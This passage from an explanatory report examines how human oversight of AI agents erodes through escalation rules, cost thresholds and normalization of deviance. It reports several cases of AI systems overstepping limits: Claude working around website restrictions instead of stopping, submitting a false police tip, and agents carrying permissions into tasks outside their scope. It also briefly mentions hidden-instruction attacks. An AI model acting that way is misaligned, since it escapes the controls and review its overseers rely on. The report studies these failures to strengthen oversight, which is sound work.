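Most systems need to disclose that they are AI only at the start of a conversation, whenever someone asks, and when a new person joins. The payments agent should therefore identify itself to a supplier it has never written to, but it doesn't need to repeat the disclosure in every notice to the office manager. If the agent gains new powers, such as agreeing prices, she and the suppliers need to know.

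Warnings about reliability belong with the answers they concern. "I can't confirm who owns this bank account" is useful beside a new account number but easy to ignore at the bottom of every message. The referrals in Reis's study show that models can adjust a warning to the urgency of a case. The eye cases, however, suggest that models don't always put disclaimers where the risk is.

An agent must give a full disclosure every time it asks for approval of a planned action, because each request is a new decision. The office manager needs the payee, amount, account and source for the hundredth new payee as much as for the first. Reports on finished work can leave routine steps in a log, but they should always include failures, side effects and anything the agent did not check.

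If the agent discloses only what has changed and doesn't mention bank details, the office manager can't tell whether they are unchanged or were never checked. A few words confirming the check remove the doubt. On day 90, the notice could read: "Seven suppliers, £11,300. All bank details match last month's. Six invoices match orders. Harlow Packaging, £1,840: no order found." She can read that in a few seconds and know which invoice to open.

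## Why escalation rules go unused

Some decisions are not the office manager's to make, however clear the agent's notices are. Changes to a supplier's bank details are supposed to go to the finance director, but by day 90 the office manager was handling them herself.

Escalation rules are especially easy to abandon unnoticed because an escalation usually happens only if somebody decides to start one. With a confirmation request, by contrast, the software holds the action until an office manager answers. When people stop escalating, the log contains no refused requests or suspiciously quick approvals to reveal the change.

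### Six parts that all have to work

An escalation rule needs a trigger, someone who recognises it, a threshold, a route, a recipient and a response. The table shows each part in the example company and one way it can fall into disuse.

| Part | In the example company | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A supplier's bank details change | An email asks to "update our remittance information", and nobody is sure that this counts |
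| Someone who recognises it | The agent or the office manager | The agent files the email with routine address updates |
| Threshold | Any change, however small | The office manager starts to leave out changes that look genuine |
| Route | A message to the finance mailbox | The director stops opening that mailbox after the company adopts a chat app |
| Recipient | The finance director | The director resents interruptions that turn out to be false alarms |
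| Response | A call to the supplier, using the number in the original contract | The director replies "fine" without calling |

One weak part is enough to make an escalation rule fail, and several slightly weak parts can have the same effect. If each of the rule's six parts works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole rule works only 53% of the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

In practice, the parts affect each other. If the director replies "fine" without calling, the office manager learns that a referral only adds a day's delay, so she refers fewer changes. The director then gets out of practice and may forget that the call was part of the job. An unread mailbox has a similar effect, but more slowly. Unless the rule requires a reply, the sender can't tell whether the director read the message and found it harmless or nobody opened it.

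An unclear trigger biases people against escalating. Someone who is unsure whether a case counts has to decide that first, and deciding that it doesn't lets her get on with her work.

### When a referral is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for deciding when to refer a case. Let p be the chance that the person or model handling the case would decide it correctly. A referral has a cost, c, in time and effort, and a wrong decision has a larger cost, w. Deciding without a referral costs (1 − p) × w on average, while referring costs c every time. Referring is therefore cheaper when

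1 − p > c / w

In words, escalate when the chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error.

Suppose a referral takes £25 worth of the director's and office manager's time, and sending money to a forged account costs £5,000. The threshold for referral is then a 0.5% chance of forgery (25/5,000). If an email arrives with new bank details and the office manager is 98% sure that it is genuine, she should still refer it, because accepting the details would cost £100 on average, compared with £25 for asking.

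Suppose the referred changes keep turning out to be genuine, and the director's replies get shorter and colder. The office manager begins to dread making referrals. If each one feels £15 worse than the last, the fourth feels like losing £70, which puts her threshold at 1.4%. The seventh feels like losing £115, which puts it at 2.3%. She is still 2% unsure about the email, but that is now below her threshold, so she enters the new details without referring the change.

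The director has misread the false alarms. If 2% of such emails are forged, there is an 89% chance that six in a row will be genuine, even if she was right to refer every one. Fifty referrals would cost £1,250 and catch one £5,000 fraud on average, so a good rule in this company should produce about 49 false alarms for each fraud it catches. Once she stops asking, she also stops finding out how the director would react, so nothing prompts her to lower her threshold again.

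The formula assumes that the recipient always gets the right answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies referrals from a weaker AI model to a stronger one and includes the chance, q, that the recipient is right. With that addition, escalating is worthwhile when

1 − p > c / w + (1 − q)

If the director is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the office manager should still refer the email. At 98% it rises to 2.5%, and she should no longer refer it. So when a director stops calling suppliers, it can make sense to stop asking, even for someone who doesn't mind the cold replies. In that case the calls need to be restored, because reminding the office manager of the rule would only send more cases to someone who doesn't check them.

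Hospital staff sometimes leave a clear rule unused. In the MERIT study (Hillman and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2005), 12 of 23 Australian hospitals introduced an emergency team that staff were supposed to call when a patient met set criteria, such as very low blood pressure. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was not significantly lower than in the other hospitals, and the missing calls may be one reason.

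Some staff may have got help another way, such as by phoning an intensive care doctor directly. The rule was also only months old, so the 30% does not show that staff had followed it and then stopped. Still, it shows that training, written criteria and a team on call are not enough to make people use an escalation rule, even when a patient's life may depend on it.

### How models decide when to refer

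An agent can refer too few cases or the wrong ones, even though it doesn't dread a cold reply. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict decisions that people had already made: whether guests cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

In each test, the model first made a prediction, then saw its own answer and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. Most prompts included a hint about how predictable the case was, such as a statement that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the hint to see how sure a model needed to be before it stopped escalating, and summarised this as the accuracy at which the model escalated half of its cases.

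The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse, showing how many times worse than a referral an error would have to be to justify that switching point.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half its cases | Implied cost of an error, in referrals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
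| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

The values over 100% come from fitting a straight line to the results. They mean the model tended to escalate more than half its cases even when the hint made the answer look almost certain.

None of these switching points is wrong in itself, because the basic prompts did not state what an error or a referral would cost. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would move the switching point from 91% to 53%, and the agent would refer far fewer cases under the same written rule. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one. For the supplier's bank details, where an error costs 200 times as much as a referral, an agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.5% sure.

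A model also needs a realistic estimate of its own accuracy. To infer that estimate, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint that stated the model's accuracy, measured how often the model escalated, and found which stated accuracy had earlier produced the same rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, the inferred estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments.

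Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, the share of cases it handled correctly rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with extended reasoning. The same statement barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which went from 62% to 64%, though it reached 79% with extended reasoning.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation worked better still. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on film preferences, which the training had left out. But it was taking its accuracy figure from the hint. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases at the four-to-one cost ratio. Few real tasks come with a reliable statement of how likely the agent is to be wrong, so an agent trained to do the calculation correctly may still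 start from a wrong estimate.

In August 2026, Shaikh simulated what happens when a model's signs of uncertainty are misleading. A weaker model that could solve 60% of problems monitored these signs and passed a problem to a stronger model when failure looked likely. Shaikh varied the share of the weaker model's failures that looked exactly like successes. When none did, the model escalated 47% of problems and the final answers were 95.2% accurate. When 30% did, it escalated only 37% and accuracy fell to 85.7%.

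The weaker model would have failed on the same number of problems in both versions, so it needed help just as often. Escalations fell only because some failures no longer looked like failures. An operator watching only the escalation rate could have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

These figures come from invented data, and the recipient was another model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is. Shaikh also tried a simple version with two real coding models on 257 programming tasks. The weaker model's uncertainty helped predict its failures, though imperfectly, and for part of a typical answer the model appeared slightly more confident when its solution was wrong than when it was right. The stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one had failed, so q may be lowest on the hardest cases.

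### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

*Act or Escalate?* gave its models an advantage over most agents by asking them outright, in the second step, whether to act or escalate. In ordinary work, an agent has to notice for itself that a person should decide. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that agents do sometimes stop to ask. But agents can also treat the point where they should stop as another obstacle to work around.

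In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A restriction is about as clear a reason to escalate as an agent is likely to get, since it marks something that somebody did not want the agent to do, at least without permission. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

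In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The agent did not stop, and for two months nobody at the company noticed and told the police. The first lapse can easily lead to the second, because a person learns about a case immediately if the agent refers it, but otherwise the company depends on somebody finding the action in the records later. Neither lapse is necessarily erosion, since the model may never have stopped reliably at such restrictions and the company may never have caught such actions quickly.

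### Tumbler Ridge: a threshold that was too high

An organisation can also follow its escalation rule as written and still miss a case it should have referred. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

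Eight months later, in February 2026, the person behind the account carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

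O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that when the company banned the account, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The rule had worked up to that point, since the automated system had flagged the account and people had reviewed it. The later parts of the rule were never used because the case fell short of the threshold.

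The threshold required both "credible" and "imminent", and the second test may have mattered as much as the first. Someone who will attack a school in eight months can be a real danger without being an imminent one. The ban was no substitute for a referral because it only closed her account. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had released her name.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" and made its criteria more flexible, because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. The company would have referred the account if it had discovered it under the new criteria.

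The wording suggests that OpenAI loosened the criteria after the ban but before the shooting, while its earlier decision still stood. The letter does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A new threshold usually applies only to new cases, so an organisation that lowers its threshold also has to decide whether to reopen cases that narrowly missed the old one.

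### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI is cautious mainly to protect the privacy of its other users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people bring up violence in ChatGPT for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier version of the policy, which let reviewers report users who posed an imminent threat to others.

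The argument against looser criteria is serious because reviewers could report many harmless people to the police. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If looser criteria picked out four of those five and 2% of everyone else, the police would receive about 204 names, about 200 of them belonging to harmless people.

Under the cost rule, a 4 in 204 chance justifies a referral if missing an attack is more than 51 times as bad as wrongly reporting someone. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a school shooting. But besides wasting police time, a false report can send armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a story, and people with violent thoughts may stop confiding in anyone if they expect the police to read their chats. A police force that receives 50 harmless names for each dangerous one may also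 start to treat the reports the way the finance director treats the office manager's messages.

These drawbacks justify some threshold above zero, but they do not show that OpenAI's June 2025 threshold was right. The company's later criteria imply that it was too high.

### A narrow rule or an overruled recommendation

On OpenAI's account, its reviewers applied a rule that turned out to be too narrow, which needs a different remedy from a rule that people have forgotten. The company had to change the criteria. Reminders, training and a better mailbox would have changed nothing, because the reviewers already had the case in front of them and considered a referral.

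The families and others suing OpenAI allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but that staff responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. If that is true, the people who understood the case best made the right recommendation, and the failure lay with whoever had authority over the referral. OpenAI denies the allegation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that political and public relations factors played no part, and that the executive named in the complaints was not involved in the original decision.

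Outsiders can't yet settle the matter, partly because they can't read the chats. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province. The province's privacy commissioner later ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

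OpenAI has since published one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that it gave no breakdown by outcome or place, so it is hard to tell from the figure how actively the rule is used.

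For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases, but has no count of referrals over violence. So nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria raised the number of referrals, or what share of flagged accounts led to a referral. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

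### How to read a record of zero escalations

A count of referrals means little without an estimate of how many cases should have been referred. This includes a count of zero, which an organisation may take as a sign that nothing went wrong.

Suppose that the example company has 60 suppliers and each changes banks about once every 12 years. The finance director should then receive about five referrals a year. If the changes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of scattered events. The chance of seeing none when the expected number is m is

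e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718. With five expected, a working rule would produce an empty year only about 0.7% of the time. The director should suspect that the rule has fallen out of use. A company with six suppliers would expect only 0.5 referrals a year, and its chance of an empty year is about 61%, so the same record would be unremarkable.

The director might start by thinking an escalation rule is equally likely to be working or to be one that never produces an escalation. If a working rule would be expected to produce five escalations a year, a year with none leaves less than a 1% chance that the rule works. If it would be expected to produce only 0.5, a year with none leaves about a 38% chance, so the director has learned very little.

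A single referral isn't very reassuring either, because when five are expected, a working rule would produce one or none only about 4% of the time. People may be referring the changes that look odd and handling the rest themselves, much as the office manager did once her threshold had risen.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the expected number, and events can cluster. If a large bank closes and ten suppliers move to other banks in the same month, several quiet years may follow, which makes an empty year more likely than the formula indicates. Counting the triggers directly is often better than estimating them. The payment system records every change of account number, so the company can compare that list with the director's messages. If four account numbers changed and the director heard about none of them, the rule is not working.

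Some triggers leave no such record. For example, nobody records when an agent should have been less sure of itself. In those cases the company can only run a drill or wait until enough referrals would be expected. If the rule is working, the chance of seeing no referrals falls to 5% once about three are expected. That takes roughly seven months for the company with 60 suppliers and six years for the company with six.

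## How organisations come to accept the weaker practice

A company that discovers its escalation rule has stopped working may find that nobody on the staff remembers following it. Suppose the office manager trains her replacement in her last week. She shows him how she does the job, which includes approving new payees from her phone. He may never open the written policy. If he does, he will probably think it is out of date, since months of payments have gone out without trouble.

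One employee knew she was supposed to open each invoice before approving it, but she stopped doing so. Skipping this step saved her ten minutes each time and nothing went wrong, so her colleagues came to expect approvals within seconds. A new employee now learns her shortcut as the rule, and if he opens every invoice, his colleagues will think he is slow.

### Three accounts of drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because an O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had openly documented O-ring damage on earlier flights. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) summarises Vaughan's account, in which each safe return made the next damaged seal more acceptable, until people regarded the damage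 as normal.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) stress that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. But a tight schedule had reversed the burden of proof. Earlier in the programme, someone would have had to show that a flight was safe. When engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold the night before the launch, they had to show that it was unsafe, and they could not.

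Scott Snook, a US Army colonel, developed the idea of practical drift from a different disaster. In 1994, two American fighter jets patrolling northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters, killing 26 people, according to the safety magazine ISHN. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook describes this drift as a "slow steady uncoupling" of practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the common rules to its own work, which causes little trouble while the units operate separately. When they suddenly depend on each other, each expects the others to follow a procedure that all of them have abandoned. In the 1994 case, the helicopters and fighters were using different radio frequencies, so their crews could not talk to each other.

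The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen puts more weight on everyday pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argues that people have some freedom in how they do a task and use it to save effort, while their managers push them to save money. Both pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but people keep trying small variations, and one may eventually cross the boundary.

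Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had decided on its cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, each trying to save money or time. None of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

The three accounts overlap, but they direct attention to different things.

| Account | What changes | Main cause | How it could happen in the example company |
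|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | What people regard as acceptable | They take each safe outcome as evidence that the deviation is safe | The finance director sees months of two-second approvals in the log and decides that they are good enough |
| Snook | How closely each group follows the common rules | Each group adapts the rules to its own work | The office manager stops opening invoices because she thinks the software matches them to orders, while the IT contractor has switched off the matching because he thinks she opens them |
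| Rasmussen | How much safety margin is left | Pressure to save money and effort | The company doubles the number of requests that one person answers and gives her no extra time |

The best response depends on why the organisation accepted the weaker practice. The director needs evidence other than the lack of losses. The office manager and the contractor need to talk to each other. In the last case, more training would help little unless the company also reduced the workload.

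Rasmussen also questions whether departing from a written rule is always a fault. He observes that people practically never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. An office manager who ignores a badly written rule may be helping the company. When policy and practice differ, someone has to work out which of them should change.

### A measured case: the Bedford crash

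On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, during an attempted takeoff, killing all seven people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the aircraft's control surfaces still to protect them from wind while it is parked. After starting the engines, pilots are supposed to move each control as far as it will go. Neither pilot did this check, which would have revealed the problem immediately.

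A recorder on the aircraft held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, all with the same two pilots. Across the 175 takeoffs before the crash, they completed the check twice and did part of it 16 times. According to the NTSB, 98% of takeoffs lacked a complete check. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the takeoffs that had a check, so readers can see how the habit changed.

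| Takeoffs | Complete checks | Partial checks | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 26–50 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| 51–75 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 76–100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 101–125 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| 126–150 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 151–175 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

The pilots did at least part of the check before 8 of the first 14 takeoffs, but before only 10 of the next 161. They had already flown this aircraft for about seven years, so these flights probably came at the end of a longer decline. A contract pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier said his colleague did a complete check every time. If that is right, at least one of the pilots used to do the full check routinely and gradually stopped.

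Both pilots completed refresher courses in September 2013, within weeks of the start of the recording, so lack of training is a poor explanation. The investigators could not ask the pilots for their reasons, but they suggest that people begin to see a check that never finds anything as unimportant, skip it, and eventually share an understanding that skipping it is fine. An office manager who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is in much the same position.

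The two pilots had also flown almost exclusively with each other. A large airline keeps pairing its pilots with new colleagues, who may object to a missing check. In this small company, one of the two was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that pilots followed procedures.

The company looked safe on paper. Its manual required the checklists, and a letter from the owners warned that pilots who wilfully ignored procedures could lose their jobs. It passed outside safety audits in 2010 and 2012. The auditors did not watch a flight in 2012 because none was planned during the audit. The NTSB doubts that watching one would have revealed the full extent of the problem, since the pilots might have behaved differently. Analysing the recorder's data would have revealed it, but the company had no programme for doing so.

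A mechanical safeguard should also have prevented the takeoff, even without the check. With the gust lock on, the throttle levers were supposed to move no more than 6 degrees. On nine other aircraft of the same type, investigators found that the levers moved three to four times as far. This limit had apparently never worked, unlike the pilots' check, which had eroded. The manufacturer had relied on a review of engineering drawings to show that the design met the rules, and the aviation regulator had accepted this without a test of the mechanism itself.

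The NTSB thought other crews might be skipping the check too, and asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out. The association's study, NBAA (2016), found that nearly 18% of 144,000 business flights took off after an incomplete check or none, according to Flying magazine. Omitting the check was common, but the Bedford pilots did it far more often than most. Nearly all those other flights presumably landed safely, as the Bedford pilots had done 175 times, which gave everyone involved another reason to think the check didn't matter.

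### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies gradually lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger was mainly concerned with attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and a lack of past incidents is poor evidence of the risk they pose.

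Barkett and colleagues apply the same idea to AI developers. They look for four conditions that preceded earlier disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside oversight that loses its independence. They find signs of all four. For example, developers often define, carry out and enforce their own safety evaluations.

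The paper gives better evidence of how drift could happen than of whether it is happening. Its main cases are the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It includes no companies that relaxed a rule and came to no harm, so the cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster. The paper acknowledges this, and that a company revising its safety rules may be learning rather than drifting.

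One proposed test treats rule changes that follow new safety information as a sign that a company is learning, and rules loosened after a competitor gets ahead as a sign that it is normalising deviance. By that test, Anthropic's suspension of live internet access after Claude's unintended actions on real websites looks like learning. One decision proves little about a company, but researchers could apply the test to years of published policies.

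In some ways, the comparison understates the problem with everyday use of agents. The Bedford pilots took nine months to make 175 uneventful takeoffs, while a developer who answers 60 permission requests a day gives 175 approvals in three days. The aircraft also changed little between flights, whereas a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight, making last month's record weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

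The comparison is also imperfect. O-ring damage was a warning that engineers could inspect and measure after each flight, but an agent that reads private files it should have left alone may leave no damage to inspect. However, software can log every request, approval and skipped check, so an operator who reviews the logs has a better chance of spotting drift than NASA did.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes AI as a remedy for drift among people, arguing that even an imperfect system that keeps checking can interrupt a chain of errors when human operators are tired or have grown used to a deviation. This is plausible, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat while the testers' fell. But people still have to respond to what the system finds, and they can learn to ignore its warnings too.

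### How the three erosions feed each other

Suppose a fraudster sends the example company an invoice from "Harlow Packaging Ltd" with a new account number. Harlow Packaging is already a supplier, so the rule on changed bank details should apply, but the payments agent treats it as a new payee.

On day 1, the agent's request includes the payee, amount, account and source. The office manager recognises the payee, sees that the account is different and passes the request to the finance director. By day 90, the requests no longer include the account number, and the office manager approves the latest one as she did the previous forty. When the software gives her the option to turn off approval requests, she accepts.

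From then on, the agent pays new payees without waiting for confirmation. The escalation rule still applies, but it relied on her spotting unusual cases while she answered confirmation requests, which she no longer receives. The director hears of no problems, concludes that the agent handles suppliers well, and agrees that its weekly notice could be even shorter.

Repairing one safeguard may achieve little, as a rough calculation shows. The forged invoice reaches the director only if the agent asks, the request includes the account number, the office manager reads it, and she refers the case. If each of these happens 95% of the time, independently of the others, the director sees 81% of such cases. Suppose that by day 90 the figures have fallen to 60%, 50%, 50% and 60%. The director now sees 9%. Training the office manager to refer 95% of the suspicious cases she notices raises this only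 to 14%, and restoring any other single step to 95% instead raises it to 17% at most.

Because the steps affect each other, repairing one can improve another. If the agent's requests include the account number again, the office manager has more reason to read them. If both steps return to 95%, the director sees about 32% of cases.

Researchers have studied some of these links separately, but the whole chain remains an inference. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 incidents, provides some support for the step from single approvals to broader permission. It describes cases in which permissions that users granted for one purpose gradually spread to other activities. In 28 of 44 such cases, agents carried access or authority from an earlier task into later work outside the original scope. Reported incidents can't show how common this is among all agents, but they show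 that it happens outside the laboratory.

### Speed targets and blame

Checks seem slower as agents get faster, because they take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a clerk used to spend 30 minutes preparing a payment and the office manager spent 10 minutes checking it, so the check took a quarter of the total. If an agent prepares the payment in one minute, the same check takes 91% of the total. Anyone trying to speed up payments will then look first at shortening the check, although it takes no longer than before.

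A target that counts only speed makes this worse. The company might publish a weekly list of late payments, naming the person who held up each one. The list would include every delay caused by a call to a supplier, but a fraud that the office manager prevented would not appear anywhere. *Dysmemic Pressure* describes a similar incentive at NASA, which judged programme managers on how often they launched.

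Blaming the approver after a loss can help keep the weaker practice in place. Rasmussen notes that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. If the office manager approves a forged invoice, her name is in the log, and under the policy she should have checked. The director can dismiss her and regard the matter as closed. Her replacement then faces the same queue, short requests and list of late payments.

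Blame also discourages people from reporting near misses. An office manager who almost approved a forgery and caught it only because the supplier happened to phone could give the company a useful warning, but she is unlikely to do so if it would sound like a confession.

There is a reasonable case for holding approvers responsible, because an approver who personally stands to lose more from a missed request has reason to keep reading for longer. This works best when she has time to read, the request contains what she needs, and somebody checks often enough for carelessness to have consequences. Otherwise, she may find an easier way to protect herself, such as ticking a box marked "invoice checked". The Bedford pilots worked under an explicit threat of dismissal, but nobody was in a position to catch them.

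### What the law checks

Lawmakers have started to require some of these safeguards, but a legal duty can have the same weakness as a company policy. The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

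Article 26 covers deployers, who are roughly the operators discussed in this report. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article requires an operator to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Article 14 mainly requires that the means of oversight exist. Article 26 comes closer to addressing how oversight works in practice, since a regulator could ask whether a reviewer with 300 requests a day has the necessary support. An operator could still satisfy much of Article 26 with a job description, a training certificate and stored logs, even if nobody reads the logs.

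Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them, under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a small company's payments agent would probably not count as high-risk.

US state laws focus on the developers of the most advanced models. The table compares the main duties under these laws with those in the EU.

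| Law | Duty | Start | Does it check that a safeguard exists or that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems for human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly that it exists |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system, keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | That it exists, with some attention to practice |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Reveals some failures afterwards |
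| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Reveals some failures afterwards |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | 2028 | Could check either, depending on what auditors examine |

An incident report can reveal that a safeguard has failed, which a policy document can't. But both reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that looks harder for problems will have more to report, while one whose monitoring has eroded may truthfully report nothing. A shorter deadline would not have prevented a delay like the one over the false tip to the Philadelphia police if the company had not yet noticed the tip. The laws also cover only serious incidents, not the long period when people skip a check without consequences.

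According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could detect drift before it does any harm, but the company that operated the Bedford jet had passed its independent audits. Auditors in Illinois may also miss drift if they mainly compare a developer's documents with the legal requirements. They would learn more by choosing past cases and repeating the checks themselves.

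### Can a duty to have human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice, or override it in ways that make decisions worse. Requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed system. An agency can adopt software that would be unacceptable on its own, point to the person who reviews its decisions, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

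Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which fits the first part of his argument. A company could truthfully describe their review as "human approval of every sensitive command", and a customer reading that would probably not guess how many dangerous commands the testers approved.

The best reply is that such results are evidence against a particular kind of oversight. People are poorly suited to approving hundreds of nearly identical commands, but they can do other parts of the job well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of hospital software that reads head scans. The hospital has people check individual scans, and it also assigns people to look across many cases for recurring errors, declining performance and workarounds by staff. These reviewers can have the model retrained or the procedure changed. Someone reviewing a single scan is unlikely to notice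 that the software does worse for one group of patients.

Removing the duty would also harm the people affected. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person needs an official with the authority to reverse the decision, even if the official would have missed the error without a complaint.

This reply refutes the claim that human oversight is useless, but Green does not make that claim. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He has the better case on that narrower point, because a law that accepts the mere presence of a reviewer gives an operator little reason to find out whether she catches any errors. Requiring evidence would give the operator a reason, though legislators would then have to decide how many missed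 errors are acceptable, which the duties in the table do not specify.

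## Designs that rely less on repeated attention

If a reviewer catches few errors, the operator can ask her to try harder, but it can also send her fewer requests, use software to evaluate most of them, or limit the damage an agent can do when nobody notices a mistake. Each of these designs has drawbacks and can fail.

Suppose the example company has grown, and its payments agent now makes 300 requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 75 dangerous requests in a year of 250 working days. If the office manager catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, she misses about 65 a year, or about one every four working days.

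### Asking only about actions that could do lasting harm
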